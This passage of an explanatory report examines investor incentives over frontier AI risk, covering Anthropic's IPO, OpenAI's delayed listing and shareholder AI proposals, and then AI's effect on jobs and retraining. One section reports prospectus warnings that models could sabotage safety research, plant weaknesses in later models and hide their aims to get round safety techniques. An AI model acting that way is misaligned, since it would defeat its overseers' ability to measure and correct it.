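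| Owners of an equal slice of every listed company | $9.9 billion | $15 billion | $5.1 billion loss | about 0.7% |
| Society | $9.9 billion | $20 billion | $10.1 billion loss | about 0.5% |

Someone who owns only Larkfield should therefore accept about 18 times as much risk as society should, while someone who owns everything should want nearly the same limit as society.

### Why investors who own everything may stay quiet

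The example leaves out what other companies might gain from Larkfield's project. If it succeeded and brought them at least $5.2 billion in extra profit, the diversified investors' expected loss would disappear. Most big investors expect gains of this kind. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a report by the shareholder-voting campaign group Majority Action, cites a survey of 800 institutions managing over $17 trillion, in which three-quarters expected AI to bring a "profound increase in economic productivity" within ten years. An investor who believes this may want Larkfield to hurry.

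The investor would also have to know the chance of disaster. Owners of the whole market expect to lose $5.1 billion if that chance is 1% but to gain about $2.5 billion if it is 0.5%, and nobody has a test that can tell those two risks apart.

Even an investor who is sure of the numbers may leave it to someone else to stop the project. A fund manager whose clients own 5% of every listed company would save them an expected $255 million by stopping it. A fee of 0.05% a year on that money would earn the manager an extra $127,500 a year. A serious campaign against Larkfield's board could easily cost more, and the other 95% of the benefit would go to people who paid nothing towards it.

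The law gives these investors little help. In 2024 a Delaware judge dismissed a Meta shareholder's argument that directors should consider the harm a company does to its shareholders' other investments, because directors owe their duties to people as shareholders of that one company. Big funds also have to be careful how hard they press companies. In February 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, questioned whether a large investor that presses managers for changes could still use the short disclosure form meant for passive owners. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports that many funds changed how they talk to companies as a result.

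Investors also risk being sued if they ask several rivals to slow down at once. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, the biggest index fund managers, accusing them of using their stakes in competing coal companies to cut production. A fund that urged every frontier developer to delay its next model could face a similar suit.

### What an investor can do

Investors have the most influence before they invest. A private investor can refuse to invest, ask for a seat on the board or release the money in stages. These terms can favour speed. The chipmaker AMD, for instance, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in stages, as Anthropic received AMD's chips and put them to use. An investor could also favour caution by tying a payment to a successful safety audit.

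A board seat lets an investor question executives in private and vote on their plans, but investors without one can still be powerful. Microsoft had no seat at OpenAI in 2023, yet its offer to hire OpenAI's staff helped bring Sam Altman back as CEO.

Selling shares is easy but usually achieves little. Once a company has gone public, investors mostly buy shares from one another, and these trades don't change how much money the company has. A worried investor who sells will probably sell to someone less worried, who is less likely to raise objections. A disaster could still harm the seller's other investments. Heavy selling can hurt a company that needs to raise more money or pays its staff in shares, but it would encourage caution only if investors sold because of safety concerns. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its training delay in November.

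Shareholders can also sue. Suits over a board's failure to supervise a risk are very hard to win, as the Delaware cases show. Suits over misleading statements to investors are more common, but they give a company more reason to describe its risks than to reduce them.

### Suppliers who are also shareholders

Some of Anthropic's largest investors earn money when it uses more computing power. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC together bought $26.0 billion of its shares alongside its public offering in November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). Zinner notes that five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers loans to help pay for it, and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock.

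These suppliers' new shares carry no general vote, but the suppliers still have a financial reason to favour growth. If Anthropic paused for a year, a supplier would lose sales immediately, while the pause might prevent a disaster that would probably never have happened. Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Google builds its own frontier models, so they have less to gain than a single developer's owners if that developer wins a race. But they sell more computing power if all the developers speed up.

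Anthropic's contracts also push it towards speed. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. The total is roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing or spend its savings, and delaying a model usually delays the revenue from it.

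However, the same investors have made it easier for Anthropic to afford a delay. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, and it expected to keep about $117 billion more from the share sales. Google's and AMD's purchases also turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash, so Anthropic no longer has to meet chip milestones to get AMD's share. With this much money, Anthropic can survive a six-week delay, or a much longer one, if its leaders want it.

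### What Anthropic told investors about catastrophe

Anthropic warned buyers in its October prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported. The warning covers the misuse of models as weapons and models that take harmful actions without human intervention. Anthropic also told investors that:

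- its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or slip weaknesses into later models;
- its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by hiding what they are trying to do, so the company may become less able to measure how safe they are;
- the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

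Insurance may do less to make AI companies cautious if no insurer can cover a disaster this large. Insurers normally charge careless companies more and may refuse to cover the worst, but nobody charges a company for the risk of causing a disaster that no insurer can cover.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing was about 69,800 words long. Meta's had 15,600 words when it went public. Some of that length may be legal caution. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, which is far more alarming than a statement that such risks exist.

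### Why people bought the shares anyway

Investors placed nearly $500 billion of orders for shares in Anthropic's IPO, about $400 billion from institutions and most of the rest from individuals. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, points out that these orders were not binding, and that fund managers ask for more shares than they want because they expect to receive fewer. The banks' decisions are better evidence of demand. They increased the number of shares on sale, set the price at $83 after suggesting $70 to $78, and then bought all the extra shares their option allowed. The offering raised $93.5 billion, and the price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

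Investors' reported doubts were commercial. *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace* (Dina, 2026) lists questions about whether Anthropic could keep its lead, meet its revenue forecasts and pay for its computing power. Professionals also knew that the models could be dangerous. Before the offering, Lauricella asked an analyst at the research firm PitchBook about the risks facing the company, including models going rogue (*Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*).

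The buyers may have believed the warnings. Someone who believes that AI might kill everyone gains nothing by buying government bonds instead, since extinction would make those worthless too. Only the futures in which people survive matter for choosing between investments, and in many of those Anthropic does very well. Share prices are therefore a poor guide to how likely investors think extinction is. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* raised this puzzle, half as a joke, before either Anthropic or OpenAI had published a prospectus.

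The risk of a smaller disaster that bankrupts Anthropic but not the rest of the economy should lower Anthropic's share price, but not by much. A 1% chance of bankruptcy is a reason to pay about 83 cents less for an $83 share. Ordinary disagreement about next year's revenue could easily change the price by more than that.

Amazon and Alphabet each have a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, and nearly every American index fund holds both companies, so people who never bought Anthropic's stock may own some of it indirectly. Ehsan reports that Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of investment gains in a single quarter, mostly from Anthropic. A fund that wanted Amazon to press Anthropic to slow down would be asking Amazon to risk gains like these.

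### OpenAI's delayed share sale

OpenAI filed confidentially for its own public offering in June 2026. By the end of the month it was considering a delay until 2027, reportedly because Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*).

In September Altman gave a different reason for not going public. He told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) describes this as the company's first public confirmation that it would not list its shares in 2026. That week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

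Both reasons may be true. The June report came before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so worry about the break-in can't explain why the company first considered waiting. But if it had listed in the autumn, OpenAI would have had to explain the break-in and sell shares during a public scare about AI. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether executives found it easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present problems. Anthropic sold its shares ten weeks later, so the scare did not make a listing impossible.

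Staying private did not reduce OpenAI's need for money. Days after Altman's interview, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors had offered a $1.2 trillion valuation, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. By early November the round had fallen short, according to *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026).

In December, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, as retold in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). It had secured about $11 billion. One financial adviser said there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. OpenAI now expects to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI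 Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

The reported objections were to the price and to how much cash OpenAI uses, so investors may not have been punishing the company for carelessness. Even the reduced valuation was almost 50% higher than March's $852 billion, which predated the break-in, the dismissal of three safety researchers and California's lawsuit. Fast growth may have outweighed a penalty for those events, and a single valuation can't separate the two effects.

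OpenAI's shortage of money may matter more for safety than the delayed listing. On 30 November, while still looking for up to $9 billion, OpenAI announced that it had delayed work on its next flagship model. Being cautious then put more financial strain on OpenAI than it would have put on Anthropic, which had just raised a large sum.

### What shareholders have asked for

In the United States, a shareholder who has owned as little as $2,000 of a public company's stock for three years can usually put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Few of these proposals were about AI before 2024. Zepralka and colleagues counted 12 AI proposals in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. About nine in ten reached a vote, but none had won a majority by the time they wrote.

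Mishra's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* reports figures from ISS, which advises funds on how to vote. ISS counted 18 AI proposals filed by the end of June 2026, and 13 of them reached ballots. Average support was 7.8%, down from 10.4% a year earlier. Counts of AI proposals differ partly because people disagree about what qualifies. For example, a request about data centres' electricity use can be classed as AI or as climate.

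Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* lists the subjects that shareholders raised. Most were social, such as child safety, misinformation, targeted advertising, surveillance and the effect of automation on workers. Others concerned the board's supervision of AI, or AI's use of energy and water. In 2026, shareholders also asked about military uses. The list does not include loss of control over a frontier model, so votes on these proposals are little evidence of what investors think about the most extreme risks.

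Founders held 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet at the 2026 meetings, enough to defeat any proposal. A proposal that every other Meta shareholder supported would have received 39.2%. Dividing a proposal's total support by the share of votes the founders didn't hold gives a rough figure for support among other shareholders (the independent vote), assuming the founders voted every share against it. The totals below come from Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

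| Company | Proposal in 2026 | Total support | Estimated independent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on the risks of misusing outside data to build AI | 12.3% | 26% |
| Meta | The same | 10.2% | 26% |
| Amazon | Report on how data centres and AI affect its climate targets | 18.4% | 20% |
| Meta | A similar report | 6.9% | 18% |
| Alphabet | A similar report | 7.4% | 16% |
| Alphabet | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 8% |
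| Meta | One vote for every share | 26.5% | 68% |
| Alphabet | One vote for every share | 31.2% | 66% |

The estimates are probably a little low for Meta and Alphabet, because many small shareholders don't vote, which makes the founders' share of the votes cast larger. Amazon gives its founder, Jeff Bezos, no extra votes, and he owns less than a tenth of the company, so his votes make much less difference.

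The AI proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes, though those votes made overall support look much lower than it was among independent shareholders. About three-quarters of the independent shareholders' votes went against even the most popular AI proposal. The same shareholders voted two to one to end the founders' special shares, so they were willing to oppose management when they agreed with a proposal.

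Support has fallen as the number of proposals has grown. According to Glass Lewis, the other big adviser on voting, average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The earlier averages are based on only a few votes each year, so one popular proposal could change them a lot. Of the 18 votes Majority Action counted across all companies in 2025, independent support passed 20% in eight and 30% in five. A board may respond to a vote of that size even though the proposal failed, if only to avoid a larger one the next year.

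Shareholder proposals on AI also failed at companies without a controlling founder, including Apple and IBM. A 2024 proposal asking Netflix to report on its use of AI came closer than most, with about 43% of the vote. Hollywood's writers and actors had been on strike over AI the year before, which gave investors a recent and expensive example of the risk.

In 2026, labour groups and socially minded investors asked Walmart for a report on how AI could affect staff turnover, job losses and fairness at work. Shareholders heavily rejected the proposal, according to SightsIn Plus' *Why Walmart Shareholders Blocked an AI Employee Impact Report* (2026). The Walton family owns close to half of the company, so the proposal had almost no chance without the family's support. Large fund managers also mostly voted with the board.

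### A regulator steps back

A company can leave a shareholder proposal out of its voting papers for certain reasons, such as when it concerns ordinary business. Until recently, the company would ask the SEC's staff whether they agreed. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop judging almost all of these requests for the coming season, because a government shutdown had left them short of time and they had already published plenty of guidance. Companies still had to give notice of exclusions, and in most cases the staff replied that they had no objection, without examining the reasons.

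Amazon is an example of the possible effect. In 2025 it tried to exclude 12 shareholder proposals. The staff agreed with it on five, shareholders withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote.

Other companies were more restrained. Meta did not try to exclude any proposals in 2026, and Zepralka and colleagues found no large rise in the rate of exclusions across the market, perhaps because companies feared lawsuits, which a few shareholders did file. The clearer change was a drop in filings. Shareholders filed 275 environmental and social proposals in the first half of 2026, down from 482 a year earlier, according to the ISS figures. AI proposals held up much better than the rest.

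The rules on shareholder proposals may become stricter. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has called for a "fundamental reassessment" of the right to file them, and has suggested that companies may be able to exclude non-binding proposals where state law does not provide for them. Almost all AI proposals are non-binding. Zepralka and colleagues thought a new rule was unlikely to take effect in time for the 2027 meetings.

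### How funds and their advisers decide

Most large investors hold shares in too many companies to study every proposal, and many therefore pay ISS or Glass Lewis for advice on how to vote. The two firms' influence is shrinking. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on such firms, accusing the firms of promoting political agendas. Majority Action reports that Glass Lewis will stop offering its standard voting guidelines after the 2026 season and help each client write its own policy. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo are replacing the advisers with their own AI systems, which will help decide how to vote on proposals, including those about AI.

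Few American funds have told companies what they expect on AI. In February 2026 Majority Action found no mention of AI in the voting policies of the 25 largest American asset managers or the 25 largest public pension funds. Funds may still raise AI in private meetings or under their general rules on risk. The California teachers' pension fund, for example, asked executives at 18 companies in 2025 how AI was affecting their workers.

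Where written policies exist, they differ most over whose losses count.

| Investor | What it expects | When it may vote against a director |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco city employees' pension fund | A board that supervises AI and explains how | After poor supervision has caused material harm to shareholders |
| Vermont's pension commission | Much the same, plus responsible use of AI | After poor supervision has materially affected shareholders |
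| Railpen, which manages British railway pensions | Responsibility for social and environmental effects too | After evidence of "egregious social impact" and weak governance |

In Larkfield's case, San Francisco's policy protects owners from losses at Larkfield itself, which are only $100 billion of the $2 trillion. Railpen's policy is much closer to the interests of someone who holds shares across the whole market and will retire in the society the disaster damaged. Norges Bank, which manages Norway's oil fund, and the British manager L&G likewise ask companies to assess risks to people and society, and to have outsiders check their systems.

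Under all three policies in the table, the fund normally votes against a director only after something has gone wrong. That is sensible for a biased hiring tool, because the company can fix it and compensate the people affected. It works poorly for a 1% chance of catastrophe, since a fund would probably see 99 successful projects for every disaster and have no reason to object until it was too late.

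Majority Action thinks European funds are ahead partly because European law more clearly lets them consider social harm as part of their duty to savers. American funds have more to fear from politicians and courts if they appear to put other goals before returns. They could still argue that they are protecting returns on their clients' other investments.

### The boards' case against the proposals

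Directors usually reply that the company already manages the risk and that another report would waste time. Walmart's board called the employee report unnecessary and counterproductive, saying the company already used AI responsibly and that its tools helped workers rather than replacing them. Directors have some reason to complain about the burden, since shareholders put more than 175 proposals to a vote at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in five years, on subjects from visas to the war in Gaza. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, has likewise objected that companies spend other investors' money answering campaigners with little at stake.

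Boards also argue that shareholders shouldn't decide how directors organise their work. This was probably right about the proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee oversee AI, because that committee already has to check the accounts. Glass Lewis takes the proposal's low vote as a sign that investors will overrule a board only when they see a clear problem and a sensible solution. A proposal for a council of workers to advise Amazon on AI was even more prescriptive and received almost no votes.

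Boards have a weaker case for opposing requests for information. A report leaves decisions with directors, and the company can omit trade secrets. The report may also be the only way for an investor with shares across the whole market to learn about harm that never appears in the company's accounts. Boards have a stronger argument when they say the report would be vague and expensive, because many corporate reports are.

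Walmart could have answered that objection by publishing a few numbers each year, such as how many jobs its AI tools had changed, how many people had left those jobs and how many it had retrained. Shareholders and staff could then check the board's claim that AI frees staff from repetitive tasks so they can spend more time helping customers.

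## How is AI changing jobs, and how much warning do employers get?

Researchers have found no sign that AI has yet caused widespread job losses in the United States or Denmark, but young Americans are finding it harder to get jobs that AI can partly do. An employer like Walmart, whose shareholders asked how AI was affecting its staff, can't assume the change will stay this gradual. The software tasks that AI can complete are getting about ten times longer each year, and an employer could easily need a year to retrain people for different work.

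### Why exposure doesn't predict job loss

AI can take over a task, help a person do it faster, or create work that didn't exist before, such as checking what the AI has written. Economists define a job's exposure as the share of its tasks that current AI systems could do or speed up. A job with high exposure may disappear or employ more people than before.

Suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers, who spend half their time reading documents and the other half talking to customers and deciding what to pay. If AI can do the reading, the job's exposure is 50%. Once AI does all the reading, 50 people can handle the same number of claims. Cheaper claims handling doesn't lead to more claims, so the insurer may cut half the jobs.

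A translation agency with 100 translators and the same exposure could also halve the time each document takes. But if it then cut its prices and customers ordered two and a half times as many translations, it would need 125 translators. Something similar happened when cash machines spread across the United States. The number of bank tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, partly because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The number fell later, as customers began to bank by phone.

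Some workers already have new tasks because of AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers in late 2024. Among chatbot users, about 17% of those whose employer promoted AI had taken on entirely new tasks because of it, compared with 8% of those whose employer didn't. These tasks included checking AI output and writing rules for using it. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job.

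Exposure measures what AI could do, which may be far more than people use it for. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks actual use by matching anonymised requests to Claude with the tasks that make up each occupation. It distinguishes between people handing a task to Claude and people working on it with Claude. In January, Anthropic (2026) added measures of how complex the tasks were and how often Claude succeeded, and its June report added a survey of users. The index covers only one company's products, relies on Claude for much of the classifying, and can't show whether anyone lost a job.

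Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economic research, wrote in August that Claude was not systematically doing all the tasks of any occupation in the US government's list, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese news report. Every job still had parts that Claude couldn't do, such as meeting people or handling physical objects, which helps explain why whole jobs are hard to automate.

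### What has happened to employment

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of payroll records, provides the most detailed American evidence. Its results look more worrying than those from Denmark or from the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, partly because the three studies covered different people and dates and made different comparisons.

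| Study | Workers covered | Latest data | What it compares | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 3.5 to 5 million full-time American employees at firms using the payroll company ADP | June 2026 | More and less exposed occupations, by age | Jobs at new and very small firms |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 Danes in 11 highly exposed occupations | December 2024 | Chatbot users with similar non-users, and workplaces that encourage chatbots with others | Effects on users and non-users alike |
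| Yale Budget Lab | The American workforce | About August 2025 | The mix of occupations over time | Changes within an occupation, such as fewer young recruits |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by exposure to AI and split them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds working in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three fifths rose by about 10%. The most exposed occupations therefore employ 19% fewer young people than they would if they had kept pace with the rest (89 rather than 110 for every 100 in 2022). In July 2025 the gap was 15%.

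Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment rose about 6% across the sample and about 4% even in the most exposed fifth. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a serious problem for them barely affects the total.

The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people. Young staff already in AI-exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, and base pay changed little. A company can therefore shrink its entry-level workforce substantially without announcing layoffs.

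The best evidence that AI is partly responsible comes from combining the payroll records with the Economic Index. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to Claude. It did not fall in the same way in occupations where people mostly work alongside Claude, although newer usage data make the second pattern less clear. AI may be better at what people learn from textbooks and written procedures than at what they learn from years of practice, which would explain why recent graduates are affected first.

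### Is AI really the cause?

Rising interest rates are another possible explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's launch, and companies often hire less when borrowing costs more. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI still fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, almost the same as without the adjustment. But their measure of sensitivity is based on the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies or banks.

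Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes a larger difference. It shrank the 18-point decline to 9 points, and to 6 in another version of the sample, where the decline was no longer statistically significant. These smaller estimates are closer to AI's effect if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared. But if AI mostly does graduates' kind of work, the adjustment removes some of the effect the researchers were trying to measure.

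The pandemic also distorted the starting point, because exposed jobs held up unusually well in 2020 and then lost ground. The relative position of young people in the most exposed jobs has fallen about 30 points from its peak, and roughly 13 of those points reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 came after exposed jobs had returned to their normal position in late 2022, so a return to normal can't explain them.

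The payroll sample may also exaggerate the national change. By 2024 it showed a gap of about 13 points between the most and least exposed jobs for young people, while a large census survey showed a gap of only 2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services, where both showed a gap of more than 20 points. The Stanford results are therefore a more reliable guide for a bank or software company than for a hospital.

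The best evidence against blaming AI for job losses comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their surveys to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. Even people who used chatbots every day earned about as much and worked about as many hours as similar people who didn't. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Danish employers can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, so strict employment law probably doesn't explain the result.

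This comparison could still miss some of AI's effect. A company that hasn't adopted AI may stop hiring because it expects to adopt it, or because it is losing customers to a rival that has. The Danish records are good evidence about early chatbots but weak evidence about AI in 2026, because they end in December 2024, before AI agents could do most of what they do now.

The Yale researchers asked whether people were moving out of some occupations and into others unusually fast. They found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, as Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) reported. Their Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, describes the labour market as broadly stable. Their finding is compatible with Stanford's, because the mix of occupations stays the same if an accounting firm hires a 35-year-old instead of a 23-year-old.

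AI may be affecting pay more than employment. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, used the Economic Index to compare 321 American occupations in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). They estimated that AI reduced real wage growth by 6.7% in heavily exposed occupations after 2023, with the largest effect on low earners, but found no effect on employment. The Stanford and Danish researchers found little change in pay, so this result needs more support before employers rely on it.

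AI has probably contributed to the fall in entry-level hiring, because the decline follows how people use AI and has continued long after interest rates peaked. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in the United States and Britain. Nobody can yet say how much of the 19% gap AI caused. McCrory accepts that young people are finding it harder to get jobs exposed to AI, but points out that American employers have hired and fired unusually few people since 2022, which always hurts newcomers first.

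### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

The reasons companies give for job cuts suggest a faster change. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers, tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026 and 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). They blamed it for 54,694 in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025).

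Total announced cuts fell over the same period, from 1,170,821 to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Excluding the cuts blamed on AI, the total fell by about half. AI may be causing a growing share of layoffs, but some employers may now be blaming AI for cuts that they would have called restructuring a year ago.

The monthly figures for job cuts attributed to AI depend heavily on a few large companies. November's total was more than 16 times October's. Consumer-goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons, their highest monthly total on record. A single announcement can also cover several years of cuts. By 2030, Procter & Gamble plans to shrink the workforce that makes and ships its products by 20% to 30%.

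The 142,393 cuts blamed on AI average about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of the roughly 1.7 million people American employers have laid off or dismissed in a typical month in recent years. Employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls in November than in October, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Economists had expected a gain of 90,000, but unemployment still fell to 4%. The unemployment rate is an imperfect guide because it leaves out people who have given up looking for work.

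Executives have reasons to exaggerate AI's part in layoffs. Investors would rather hear that a company has become more efficient than that its sales are weak or that it hired too many people in 2021. A company that sells AI can present its layoffs as proof that the product works. Other executives play down AI's part because they fear angering staff, customers and politicians.

Employers may not need to announce job cuts. If 15% of an insurer's 100 claims handlers leave each year and the company replaces none of them, it will have 72 after two years without laying anyone off. Layoff counts would not include the 28 lost jobs, even if AI had made all of them unnecessary.

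AI can also lead a company to cut staff whose work it isn't doing. The company might expect AI to replace them next year, or need the money for computing power. Such layoffs are not evidence of what AI can do. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible test from Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast, which is whether an employer's plan names the work that AI will change. If an insurer says AI now reads its medical reports, for example, its staff and shareholders can check that claim.

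AI also creates jobs. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs compared 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI with 319,000 new jobs building data centres. But few laid-off claims handlers can become electricians on a building site in another state, and many of the construction jobs will end when the data centres are finished.

### How much can AI change during a retraining course?

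The AI evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR defines this length as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The length was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

Over a twelve-month course, the length would double 3.3 times, growing about tenfold. The table compares METR's rate with a hypothetical slowdown to one doubling every seven months.

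| Time available | Growth at one doubling every 3.6 months | Growth at one doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days' notice of a layoff | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Six-month course | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Twelve-month course | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Two-year degree | 102 times | 11 times |

At METR's rate, 27 hours would become about 270 within a year, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The two-year figures are much less reliable, because nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

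American law generally requires employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice before a mass layoff or the closure of a site. According to *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026), more than 4,000 workers were due to lose their jobs in December 2026 under such notices. Employers get no comparable warning from AI developers. A bank may learn on the day a new model goes on sale that the model can do a quarter of its analysts' work.

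A tenfold rise in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't mean ten times as many jobs will disappear. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with answers a computer can check, and nurses and sales managers do little work of that kind. A model that succeeds half the time may also be useless for approving mortgages, where one mistake in a hundred could be too many.

AI's ability to do longer tasks also matters much more in some jobs than in others. If a clerk's exposed tasks each take less than an hour, it makes little difference whether a model can work for 27 hours or 270. But if a consultant's projects take five weeks, AI might manage only pieces of a project today and a whole one in a year, so the employer could go from seeing little effect to a large one within a single budget cycle.

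A worker who starts a course in January to learn tasks that AI can't yet do may therefore find that AI can do them by December. The risk is lower if the course teaches skills that depend on physical work, personal trust or responsibility for a decision.

### Fast forecasts and slow adoption

In 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. The one-year mark has passed with unemployment at 4%, but Amodei's five-year window runs until 2030.

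Anthropic published three scenarios for the American economy in September 2026. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, reports that annual output in January 2030 would be $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one, compared with $33.6 trillion without AI. AI would therefore add less than 2% to output in the modest scenario and about a third in the extreme one. Employers can test their plans against scenarios this far apart, but will find them little help in choosing a single forecast. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, reports that one in five white-collar jobs could disappear within four years.

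The best reason to expect slower change is that companies have to reorganise before a new technology saves them much work. American factories began installing electric motors in the late 19th century, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines. McCrory put the share of American businesses using AI at only about a fifth in August. The others may still have to connect AI to old software, get legal approval and work out who is responsible for its mistakes.

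Even a company that has done all this can lack the staff time to check its AI agents' work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents working with Anthropic's staff ran for six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half their working week. The company was producing more code and closing more sales per person, but its staff had to spend time building tools to keep track of the agents.

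Wilmers and colleagues also found that junior positions made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring, and that managers gave more weight to judgement and the ability to work independently. Few companies will change as quickly, because Anthropic sells AI and knows more about it than almost any other employer. But the direction of change matches the Stanford payroll data, so other employers have some reason to treat Anthropic's experience as an early sign.

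AI may also spread faster than electric motors did. A company can subscribe to an AI agent in an afternoon, and the agent can help connect itself to the company's systems. New companies don't have to reorganise at all. If a startup with 20 staff can offer the same insurance as a company with 500, the older company may lose its customers, and then its jobs, before it has adopted much AI.

McCrory concluded that AI was still helping workers more than replacing them, but said this conclusion might be out of date after 12 months. The retraining course lasts at least that long, so an employer who relied on his conclusion to plan such a course in August 2026 would need to check it again before the first students finished.

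## What should employers and workers do before jobs change?

Employers should calculate how many people they would need if AI took over a little of the work and if it took over a lot, and start moving staff into other jobs before they have to dismiss anyone. Workers also gain from starting early. People who switch quickly to a new industry, occupation or region after losing a job tend to lose little pay, while similar people who adjust slowly can lose a great deal.

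### A plan for 200 claims handlers

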